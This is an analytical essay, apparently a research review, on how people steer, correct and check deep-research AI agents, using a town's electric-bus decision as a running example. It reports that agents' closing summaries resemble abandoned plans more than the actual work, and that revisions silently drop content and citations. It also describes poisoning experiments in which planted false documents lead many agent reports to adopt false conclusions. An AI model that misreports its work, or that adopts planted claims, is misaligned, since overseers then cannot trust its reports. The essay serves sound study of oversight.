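For the last study, the team designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. With only 12 people, a small gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Across the studies, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The high ratings for transparency in *InterDeepResearch* therefore don't mean that its users would catch more errors.

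An official who comes back from a meeting may read only the agent's closing summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven. This figure is approximate because a language model matched many of the summaries' statements to actions, and its results agreed with a human's on only 55 of the 99 statements checked.

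Any summary has to leave most things out, so the other finding is more worrying. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. If research agents do the same, an agent that planned to look for cold, hilly towns and gave up might lead the official to think it had found some.

### Whether intervening improves the result

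Two controlled experiments measured the effects of users intervening in an AI's work. Both used data analysis tasks, where researchers can grade the answers. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used three tools. One was an ordinary chat, another let them edit the AI's assumptions and code at each step, and the third let them edit the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task.

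People felt more in control with both editable tools, but they weren't measurably faster or more successful. In 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished when errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the whole-task tool and 8 times with the stepwise tool, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used Pista, an agent that pauses after each significant change so that the user can question or edit it. They completed 53% of the required work with Pista and 50% with a version that had no such features. With Pista, they also noticed slightly more problems (2.12 per session, compared with 1.75), wrote instructions less than half as long, and explained more fully what the agent had done.

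In both experiments, intervening changed how people felt about the work more than it changed the quality of the result, though the samples may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. Intervening might also help more with research than with spreadsheets, because the official can supply facts that the agent cannot find. But the official could also approve a flawed plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited a GPT-3.5 agent's plans for everyday tasks such as booking trips. Sabouri and colleagues cite this work as evidence that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead users.

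### Whether the agent acts on the correction

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents respond to a message in the middle of a task, using 165 tasks on websites such as online shops and maps. The first request left something out, got something wrong or included a condition the user later withdrew. The correction arrived when the agent was about 60% of the way through.

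When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks with the message and 13% without it. Mistral Large 3 completed 22% with it and 8% without it. Agents clearly use corrections, but the test doesn't measure how much sending them late reduces completion rates, because no agent got the complete request at the start.

In one of the failures, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the route planner, so it reported the wrong times. A research agent could similarly add a paragraph about steep routes but keep a savings estimate from a flat city. The official should therefore check whether the estimate has changed rather than rely on the agent's acknowledgement.

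### Asking for a revision

Once the report is finished, the official can ask for changes. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called MR DRE to find out what happens after such a request. They gave five agents 266 research questions, each with a list of points that a good report should cover. An LLM judge scored each point as missing (0), partly covered (0.5) or fully covered (1).

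A simulated user then sent feedback, and the agent revised its report. In content feedback, the user asked for one of the missing points. In format feedback, the user asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or more bullet points, that shouldn't affect the content. The third kind gave no guidance: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The test has two main measures. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score of point $i$ in version $t$ of the report, and let $T_t$ be the set of points that the user asked for before that version. For content feedback, the incorporation rate is the share of requested points that the new version covers fully:

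$$\text{Inc} = \frac{|\{i \in T_t : s_{i,t} = 1\}|}{|T_t|}$$

For format feedback, a judge simply decides whether the agent followed the request. The break rate is the share of points already covered, at least in part, whose scores fell:

$$\text{Brk} = \frac{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0 \text{ and } s_{i,t} < s_{i,t-1}\}|}{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0\}|}$$

Suppose the first report on electric buses fully covers 20 points and the official asks for one more, winter range. The agent adds it, so the incorporation rate is 100%. But it also drops two of the old points and reduces three others to a passing mention. Five of the 20 points are now worse, so the break rate is 25%. If all points count equally and a passing mention earns half a point, the report's total falls from 20 to 17.5 despite the addition.

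The results look much like this example:

| Agent | Incorporation rate, content | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
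| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

According to the paper's summary, revising damaged 16–28% of the content already covered, which matches the range of the agents' averages over the three kinds of feedback. For content feedback alone, the average is 31%. Four of the five agents wrote reports that covered less overall after a request to add something. Every agent also lost some coverage when asked to change the format.

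In one case, the user asked only for more variety in sentence length in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent wrote shorter, punchier sentences, added a comparison with Sherlock Holmes, and left out a paragraph. In another case, the user asked for more detail on an AI model's creative abilities. The revised report listed 20 sources, down from 34, and an opening passage lost all seven of its citations.

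Revision generally made citations worse. OpenAI's reports averaged about 21 claims supported by their cited sources before content feedback and 11 after it. When Perplexity's agent had to reflect on its own work, 68% of its revised reports contained no citations. A reader would notice if a report had no citations, but probably not if a long report had lost ten supported claims.

### Repeated requests

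Chen and colleagues also had the agents keep revising up to a fourth version on 75 of the questions. Some agents slowly improved, while Perplexity's and Tongyi's made little or no progress. In the last round, all of them still broke roughly 20–30% of the points their reports had already covered. They also undid earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent met 90% of the requests in its first revision, but its fourth version satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to then, even though the earlier messages were still in its context window.

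Reports gained more, and break rates went down, when one message asked for several missing points instead of one. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but the result suggests that the official should collect corrections and send them together.

### Two attempted fixes

The team tried two ways to limit the damage. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a precise list of edits, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, the research agent was replaced for the revision by Qwen3-30B, a separate model that is good at following instructions and had a search tool.

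The list of edits and the separate reviser both lowered the break rate after content feedback. For OpenAI's agent, it fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the list and to 10.7% with the reviser. For DR Tulu, it fell from 25.6% to 14.1% with the list and to 9.5% with the reviser. Reports now covered more after the revision than before it. Breaks after format feedback were harder to reduce, and DR Tulu's rate stayed close to 13.1%.

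Neither change solved the problem with citations. After content feedback to OpenAI's agent, the share of its cited claims that were supported by their sources fell by 22 percentage points with neither change, by 26 with the list of edits, and by 30 with the reviser, which kept the most content.

### How far the results apply

The simulated feedback was always clear and specific, whereas a real user might write "this feels a bit thin on costs". Chen and colleagues expect agents to do worse with vague or contradictory requests. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 30 points that it had marked as broken and agreed with about 96% of its scores. Most of the breaks it marked are therefore probably real, but the check couldn't show whether it had missed others.

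A bigger limitation is that all five agents use models that newer ones have since surpassed. A stronger model, o3-deep-research, still broke 19.1% of covered points after content feedback, but the team tested it on only ten questions, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found related damage in newer models. They gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an organisation's accounts into separate files by category and then merging them again. Any difference from the original counted as damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost between 3% and 6% of the content after two edits, and an average of 25% after twenty. Letting models edit files with tools didn't help, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with them.

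These edits reorganised whole documents, so the percentages aren't comparable with break rates. They do suggest that newer models cause less damage with each edit, but that the damage still accumulates.

### Catching what the revision broke

The official will check a revision by looking for the requested change, such as a new section on winter range. With incorporation rates above 90%, the official will nearly always find it and be satisfied. But the same revision may have removed the warning that a grid upgrade can take years. To notice the missing sentence, the official would have to remember the old report or compare all 25 pages against it after every revision.

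Software could make this comparison by marking every difference between the two versions, as word processors do. It should compare the texts directly, because the agent's own list of changes could leave something out. Marked differences work well when the agent has changed a few paragraphs. If it has reworded the whole report, nearly everything will be marked, and a list of claims and citations that appear only in the old version would help the official more.

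Locking passages would prevent the damage. The official could lock everything except the section on range, and the software would reject any edit elsewhere. This works well for format changes and small additions, but it is riskier when the new evidence affects the rest of the report. If winter range reduces the savings, for example, a locked recommendation to replace all 40 buses may now be wrong.

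Participants in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues had the opposite problem. When they changed an early step, the tool regenerated the later ones and discarded their edits. One participant wanted the tool to highlight the parts that the change had made invalid and leave the rest alone. A research agent could do this if it recorded which notes each passage depends on, like the graph in *InterDeepResearch*. Pista keeps the old version and creates a new branch for the changed one, a feature that 15 of the 16 participants in its study used.

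None of these studies tested marked differences or locked passages on research reports, so the effect of either feature on the break rate is unknown. The official can get much of the benefit without new software by asking the agent for only the new section and pasting it into the original report. This would keep the warning about the grid, but the official would have to update the summary and the savings estimate by hand.

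## Who chooses the sources

A user can correct a report many times and still miss evidence on a page that the agent never read. The agent can use a page only if the page's owner lets the agent read it, a search returns it, and the agent chooses it over other results. The user can restrict which sources the agent uses or add private documents.

### What the agent can find and open

Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors that may read the site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Some of those crawlers may only collect training data, so the effect on research reports is probably smaller than this gap. Still, an agent that obeys robots.txt,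 as *VeriTrace* (2026) does, will have easier access to misinformation sites than to reputable news sites.

VeriTrace also does not access pages behind paywalls or logins. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer warn that such limits make agents rely too heavily on open-access papers. They want an agent to alert the user when it can't open a source, so that someone can fill the gap by hand.

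The search engine further limits which sources an agent can choose. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. These were everyday chats, so the results may differ for deep research. ChatGPT's searches returned about 14 pages per query and DeepSeek's about 5. Ten websites supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both sets of results but were absent from Claude's. If an official asked ChatGPT and Claude about electric buses, the two models could therefore have different websites to choose from.

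The order of the results matters too. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Open Deep Research a fixed collection of documents for each of 36 tasks. Each document had a score from −1 (evidence against a claim) to 1 (evidence in favour). The team ran every task twice, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the paired runs.

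Xiao and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the average score of the whole collection from the few documents an agent reads. For a search of $K$ rounds over $N$ documents, the basic estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N p_t}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average score that a model predicts for all the documents, $m_t$ is its prediction for the document opened in round $t$, and $Y_t$ is that document's actual score. Dividing by $p_t$, the chance that the agent would open the document, gives more weight to documents it was unlikely to choose. The team then moved the estimate halfway back toward $\bar m$ to make it more stable. The average error was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for a plain average of the documents read. A developer can use the method to audit an agent, but it requires a complete list of candidate documents and a record of the probabilities,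 and the official has neither for the open web.

### How the agent picks among the results

A website's name can influence an agent even when the content is the same. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. The study compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated the results so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

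The agents often chose a worse item because of the website it came from. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, the figure was 2%.

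The team tested the effect of the name separately from that of the content by swapping the website names shown beside two items without changing the text. Every model chose an item more often when the preferred name appeared beside it. The increase ranged from 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points for academic papers and reached 64.7 points for products.

Training can create such a preference. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models learned to use its name as a sign of quality, and later chose its product 70–75% of the time over an equally good one from its rival.

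An agent can rarely check a publisher's work, so it is sensible to rely partly on the publisher's name. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources conflict, models favour governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also found strong and predictable preferences in several of the 12 models tested. These preferences help only if the name is genuine and the publisher knows the subject.

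### What kinds of sources reach the report

Two agents can draw on very different numbers of sources to answer the same question. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times. The OpenAI agent cited only 21 different sources across all its reports, and 94% of its citations went to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. Filings are a good source for last year's revenue but a partial one for a company's prospects. The Anthropic agent cited 391 different sources, and on average two of its reports shared only 5% of their sources. A single report from that agent therefore cites only a small sample of the sources it might have used.

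Whether a site gets cited seems to depend less on its quality than on its popularity or how closely its pages match the question. Amani and colleagues found that the sites chatbots cited were more popular than those in the search results as a whole. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that citation was closely linked to a page's fit with the question and its overlap with other sources, while a standard site-quality score predicted citation only weakly.

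A source's quality also depends on the question. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) rates each type of source by subject. For education, it gives peer-reviewed research a 5 and individual blogs a 2. Individual blogs get a 3 for career advice, where personal experience is less likely to do harm. Similarly, a manufacturer's website may be the best source for a bus's battery capacity but one of the worst for its range on an icy hill.

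Agents can also miss recent work. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked OpenAI's and Google's agents to survey research on language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both agents cited Facebook and Reddit, and mostly relied on existing surveys instead of the original papers. An ordinary Google search found newer and better work. The test covered six reports, which the researchers rated themselves, and both products have changed since.

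### What one false document can do

*DRNOISE* showed that one false page can make an agent's accuracy on short questions collapse. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same happens with full reports in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* For each of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, they chose a conclusion and checked by hand that it was false. One was that a chemistry program had gained a feature that solved the user's problem. They then had a model write 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions, varying the style and the apparent authority of the publisher. They added the documents to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

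The team tested two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. An LLM judge counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own, and its decisions matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports. Without the false documents, no report endorsed the conclusion. With one available, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, raising the rate to at most 61.0%, with three documents.

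The researchers also gave the documents to Gemini Deep Research as local files while it searched the web normally. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The table shows how the rate varied with the apparent source, with up to three documents per task:

| Apparent source | Open systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
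| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The publishers were invented, so the agents were responding to how authoritative the sources looked. Format influenced the open systems more than the institution did, while Gemini was much better at discounting low-authority institutions.

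Timing had the largest effect. The open systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before writing. When the documents appeared early, later searches could still find evidence to displace the false claim. Moving the documents up or down the list of results changed the average by less than two points. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results, because their agent opened one document per search, so the order determined what it read, while Zhu and colleagues' agents received ten results at a time and could use any of them.

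A false document can mislead an agent only if the agent retrieves it, and configurations differed in how often they retrieved false documents and how often they then adopted the conclusion. WebThinker with the Qwen model retrieved false documents in 98% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 51% of those. With Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved them in 72% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in 76% of those. A better search filter would help the Intern-S1-Pro configuration more, and better judgement would help both.

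### How well the checks worked

The three models were among five that had checked every document beforehand, and the team kept only documents that all five judged misleading. During research, the three still accepted these documents' conclusions, so checking a document is evidently easier when that is the whole task.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first added an instruction to the user's request, telling the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources confirmed it. The second had another agent check the finished report claim by claim and revise it.

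| Defence | False conclusions adopted, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the run | 37–57% |
| Check after the run | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction with the check worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination (62%) did worse than either the instruction (57%) or the check (58%) alone. The checking agent searched the same results as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. A checker with different sources might do better, but the team didn't test this.

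The experiment shows that one convincing false page can be enough to make a report wrong once an agent finds it. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary reports are wrong, because the researchers wrote the documents to match each task and put them where the agents would search. An agent is less likely to find a false page on the web, where it is one among millions.

### Pages written for AI systems

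Website owners have good reason to compete for mentions by AI agents, because a site increasingly has to be mentioned by the AI to be seen at all. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 1% of people who saw an AI summary in Google clicked a source. Changing pages to win these mentions is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

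Much of the usual advice on GEO may not work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed AI answers in two markets for 90 days. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions were cited more often, but among pages on the same website, the recommended practices made no apparent difference. The AI system's own search explained which pages were cited much better than any feature of the page did. Every page that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results, which were in an order unlike Google's or Bing's.

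A company can benefit from how agents find sources even if everything it publishes is accurate. For example, a manufacturer might publish a page titled "How much does an electric bus save a town?", while a northern bus operator puts its range figures in an appendix to its annual report. The agent is more likely to find the manufacturer's page.

Strangers can also add material to sites that agents already visit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that systems such as Storm store sources and interim findings that shape the final report, so a false claim may influence much more than the paragraph that cites it. The risk is greater for an agent whose searches often return Reddit pages.

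### Four ways to restrict the sources

Products offer several kinds of restriction, which guarantee different things:

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strict list of permitted sites | The agent opens no other website | The list omits a site the user doesn't know, or all the sites share an interest |
| Preference for some sites | Nothing about any particular page | The agent uses a brochure because it fits the question better |
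| Exclusion of some sites | The agent doesn't open those sites | Another site repeats their figures |
| Private or licensed collection only | The agent searches a known set of documents | The collection is outdated or has gaps |

These guarantees hold only when software enforces the restriction. Even then, the model can write from what it learned in training. A strict list should therefore come with a rule for what the agent does when the listed sites have nothing useful. Jaradeh and Auer propose that the agent stop and report that no qualifying evidence exists. Otherwise, it may fill the gap from its training or claim more than a weak source supports.

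### Source instructions in the prompt

Without a suitable setting, the user can only write an instruction such as "use academic sources" or "ignore manufacturers". Agents may not follow such instructions well, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Tay, a librarian, notes in the 2025 essay *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that general agents may struggle to keep to academic sources even when told to.

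Song and colleagues tested instructions on five models choosing between equally suitable products. The prices were often missing, and the models tended to treat a preferred shop as cheap. Telling them that the website had no bearing on the price changed their choices by 1.3 points at most. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. Telling a model to find the missing fact may therefore work better than telling it to be impartial.

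Telling an agent what to emphasize doesn't necessarily change its sources either. In some runs, Sharma and Suchdev asked two agents to pay special attention to growth, and in others to resilience. Most reports addressed the requested theme, but neither agent's cited sources changed detectably. With six runs per prompt, the study could have missed a small change.

Agents may be especially likely to break prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in long sessions stop following prohibitions sooner than positive instructions. Its 4,416 trials didn't concern the choice of sources, but the official would still be wise to enter excluded sites as a setting and use the prompt for positive requests, such as "find winter figures from bus operators".

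### Choosing sources for the bus question

Choosing the sources can make a search one-sided, even though it seems like a remedy for that. Suppose ten pages are relevant to whether savings would cover the price of the town's buses. Three manufacturers and two clean-transport groups say yes, four operators in cold towns say no, and in a university study the answer depends on the route. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Xiao and colleagues use, the average is 0.1, so the pages are almost evenly divided.

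If the official permits only the manufacturers' sites, or only those of the clean-transport groups, the average becomes 1, and the report recommends replacing the fleet. If the official permits only the four operators' sites, the average becomes −1. Every citation could still be accurate in either case. Averaging all the sources isn't right either, because it gives a brochure the same weight as three winters of operating records.

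A better list would match sources to each part of the question. Manufacturers can supply battery sizes, other towns' contracts show what buyers paid, and operators in cold places can report winter range. The grid company is the best source on the depot's connection. The official could also include someone who would lose money if the town went electric, such as a diesel supplier, because its objections may be worth checking even if the official disregards its conclusions.

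The official can only list sites they know about, so an open search should probably come first. A second run, restricted to a varied selection of the sites found in the first, would show whether the recommendation depends on the sources. If the recommendation changes, the official knows which figures to examine. Two runs take twice the time and money, and their results can differ by chance, but for 40 buses the second run seems worth doing.

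### Academic collections and the open web

Academic research tools search a fixed collection of scholarly papers, so the user doesn't choose the sites. Tay prefers them to general agents for academic work, partly because the best ones almost never invent references. The software can give each passage an ID and have the model cite only the ID. It then replaces each ID with the real reference and flags any that match nothing. This ensures that the cited paper exists, but it may not support the claim.

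A bounded collection can also keep out brochures and anonymous posts. Jaradeh and Auer suggest permitting only peer-reviewed work, perhaps from highly ranked journals. They cite one study in which such a filter removed 35% of irrelevant material without losing relevant papers. They also warn against favouring English-language and high-impact journals, a bias that filtering by rank could make worse. Such a filter might well have excluded some of the African research that Azime and colleagues were looking for.

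Academic collections include papers that haven't been reviewed and papers that have had little influence. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined the 262 references that Asta, the Allen Institute's research tool, gave for ten questions. Three venues supplied 29% of them. One was arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review. Of the 262 references, 56 had been cited more than 100 times each, and 28 had never been cited. An uncited paper may just be new, so a tool that excluded uncited papers would miss recent work.

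The case for the open web is strongest when a question is recent, local or practical. Tay acknowledges that academic collections can lack books and current policy, and describes how Undermind, an academic search tool, adds a quick web search to fill these gaps. For the official, a scholarly collection may hold the best measurements of batteries in the cold, but it is unlikely to contain this year's bus prices, another council's minutes, or the grid company's waiting time for a new connection.

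## What makes a report legible

A good list of sources gives the agent better material, but the official still has to check whether the finished report is right. A report is legible if its intended reader can tell, with reasonable effort, whether its claims and conclusions hold. Legibility depends on who the reader is, what the report is for and how much time there is. An engineer at the depot could check a page on battery wear that the official can't. A report may be legible enough for deciding whether to look into electric buses, but not for deciding to buy 40 of them. A council member with ten minutes before the vote needs a different report than an official with a free afternoon needs.

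Researchers define legibility inconsistently, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out. Some ask whether a person can follow a text, and others whether a weaker model can catch the errors in it. The definition above is closest to the one in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses the word for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and measures it by how accurately people judge solutions under a time limit. A similar test for reports would give readers sound and unsound versions and measure how often they can tell which is which in, say, half an hour.

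### Qualities that are easy to confuse with legibility

A legible report helps readers accept its conclusion if it's true and reject it if it isn't. A report can be accurate without being legible, because readers may have no way to tell that it's right. Readable prose makes a report easier to check, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that fluent prose can also conceal weak reasoning or unsupported claims. A persuasive report makes readers more likely to accept its conclusion whether or not it's true.

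Observability is about what the agent did during its run. Jaradeh and Auer want agents to keep an audit trail that links every statement to the search query, a permanent identifier for the source, and the reasoning step that justified including it. This could make a report more legible because the official could go straight from a figure to its origin, though a raw log of several hundred searches probably wouldn't help.

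Interpretability concerns the computation inside the model, which the official doesn't need to understand. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how an AI reached its answer, provided it lets a person check the answer. A complete list of a model's numerical weights would describe the computation accurately but wouldn't help anyone check the answer.

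### Four reports on the same buses

Suppose the agent correctly advises the town to electrify only its 12 flattest routes, but gives the savings without a calculation and attributes them to "industry data". The report is accurate but illegible, because the official can't confirm any of it in the time available.

Suppose the agent repeats its claim that 40 electric buses will save $800,000 a year, but shows the multiplication and links to the city study. The official opens the link, sees that the buses in the study ran on flat routes in mild weather, and rejects the claim within three minutes. This report is wrong but legible, and it does much less harm than a wrong report that nobody can refute.

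A third version is fluent, and every citation supports the sentence beside it. It gives the correct price of a bus and the correct saving in the flat city, then concludes that savings will cover the cost in this town. The error is assuming that the flat city's saving applies to steep, cold routes, and following the links won't reveal it. The most important part of this report is legible only if the agent states that assumption next to the conclusion, so that the official, who knows the routes, can reject it at once.

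Finally, the agent might base its recommendation on a detailed model of battery wear and include all the equations. The depot's engineer could check the model in an hour, but the official couldn't check it at all, so the report would be legible only to the engineer. If the town paid the engineer to check it, the fee would be part of the cost of checking.

### The arithmetic of checking

Checking effort is the time and skill a reader needs to verify a claim. Checking a report's 120 claims at two minutes each would take four hours. Each check will probably take longer unless the links lead to the right passage.

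Most readers would check a sample instead. If a share $s$ of the claims is sound and the reader picks $n$ at random, the chance that all of them hold is roughly

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ hold}) = s^n$$

The chance that all ten checked claims are sound is about 3% if 70% of the report's claims are sound, and about 60% if 95% are, as when six of 120 are unsound. Twenty minutes of checking is therefore enough to expose a bad report, but a report that passes may still contain unsound claims. To get the chance of missing all six below 5%, the official would have to check 47 claims, which takes more than an hour and a half.

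The formula also treats all claims as equally important. If the recommendation depends on a single figure, such as the saving per bus, a random sample of ten claims has only a one in twelve chance of including it. The official would do better to work backwards from the recommendation and spend eight minutes checking the four claims behind it: the price difference, the saving per bus, the life of a bus and the cost of the grid connection.

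Clustered errors are easy to miss when a reader checks one section instead of sampling claims from the whole report. Suppose a report has 12 sections of ten claims each, and 30 claims are unsound. If the unsound claims are scattered at random, a reader who checks one section has about a 5% chance of finding none. If they are all in three sections written by one subagent, the chance is 75%.

Readers can work backwards from the recommendation only if they can tell which claims it depends on. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that prose makes this difficult because it hides many of the connections between claims, evidence and assumptions. A report may state a limitation without adjusting the claims it affects, for example by mentioning winter range on page 19 but leaving the savings on page 4 unchanged. Each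 reader has to reconstruct the connections before checking the argument. If 15 council members each spent four hours on the bus report, that would take 60 hours in total.

Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside each scientific paper, a graph of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing which parts support, expand or contradict each other. The author records this structure once, and readers can then inspect one part at a time. Ma has built a proof-of-concept prototype. A research agent could produce such a graph for every report, but it might draw links that its evidence doesn't justify, so readers would have to check the links too.

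### The argument from verification

Some people conclude from these costs that AI-written research is often not worth having. The argument goes like this:

1. A report may contain errors that the reader can't detect just by reading it.
2. The reader can therefore check it, accept it unchecked, or do the research again.
3. A reader who accepts it unchecked has no good reason to believe it.
4. Checking it saves nothing if that costs as much as doing the research.

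It follows that a report is useful only if checking it costs less than doing the work. In fact, the requirement is stricter, because a reader who finds that the report is wrong still has to do the work. If $p$ is the chance that the report passes the check, checking pays off only when

$$C_{\text{check}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{work}} < C_{\text{work}}, \quad\text{or}\quad C_{\text{check}} < p\,C_{\text{work}}$$

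Suppose the research would take the official eight hours and checking the report takes four. If the report has an 80% chance of passing, the official spends 5.6 hours on average. If it has a 50% chance, the average is eight hours and the agent saves no time. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic, since the official could often repair a faulty report instead of starting again.

Fok and Weld use a maze to show why it helps when an AI's answer is easy to check. If the AI says only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the path, the person can quickly check it. Fok and Weld then reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three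 of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the outcomes were already published.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea more directly. It reports five studies in which 731 people were given mazes and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, they did, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check or a correct answer paid more. They seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so making reports easier to check should lead to more checking.

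An explanation that is quick to read can make errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people often used the underlying evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

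### Objections to the argument

The third premise is false if the system has a good record. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Relying on the AI, which means acting on its answer without checking, is sensible here even if the answer turns out to be wrong. They therefore judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. A town could also rely on an agent that had passed careful tests on similar questions. But somebody has to run those tests, and the results may no longer apply if the company changes the model or the question involves an unusual town.

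Checking also isn't worthwhile when little is at stake. If an unchecked report has a 20% chance of misleading the official and wasting two hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes, which doesn't justify a four-hour check. But for a purchase of 40 buses, the loss could be millions of dollars.

People may also skip the check when the stakes are high, because reports are so cheap to produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of human verification, which encourages companies to use unverified output and lets hidden risks build up. In an extreme example from *VEX-Bench* (2026), two models wrote false news articles for about 0.1 cents each, while checking one with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. A research report costs more to write, around a dollar or two in the IDRBench tests, but still far less than four hours of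 an official's time.

Partial checks weaken the argument further. Fok and Weld suggest that an AI could help by drawing only 90% of the path through a maze, since the person would have little left to work out. Similarly, the official can check just the four claims the recommendation depends on and skip the history of electric buses.

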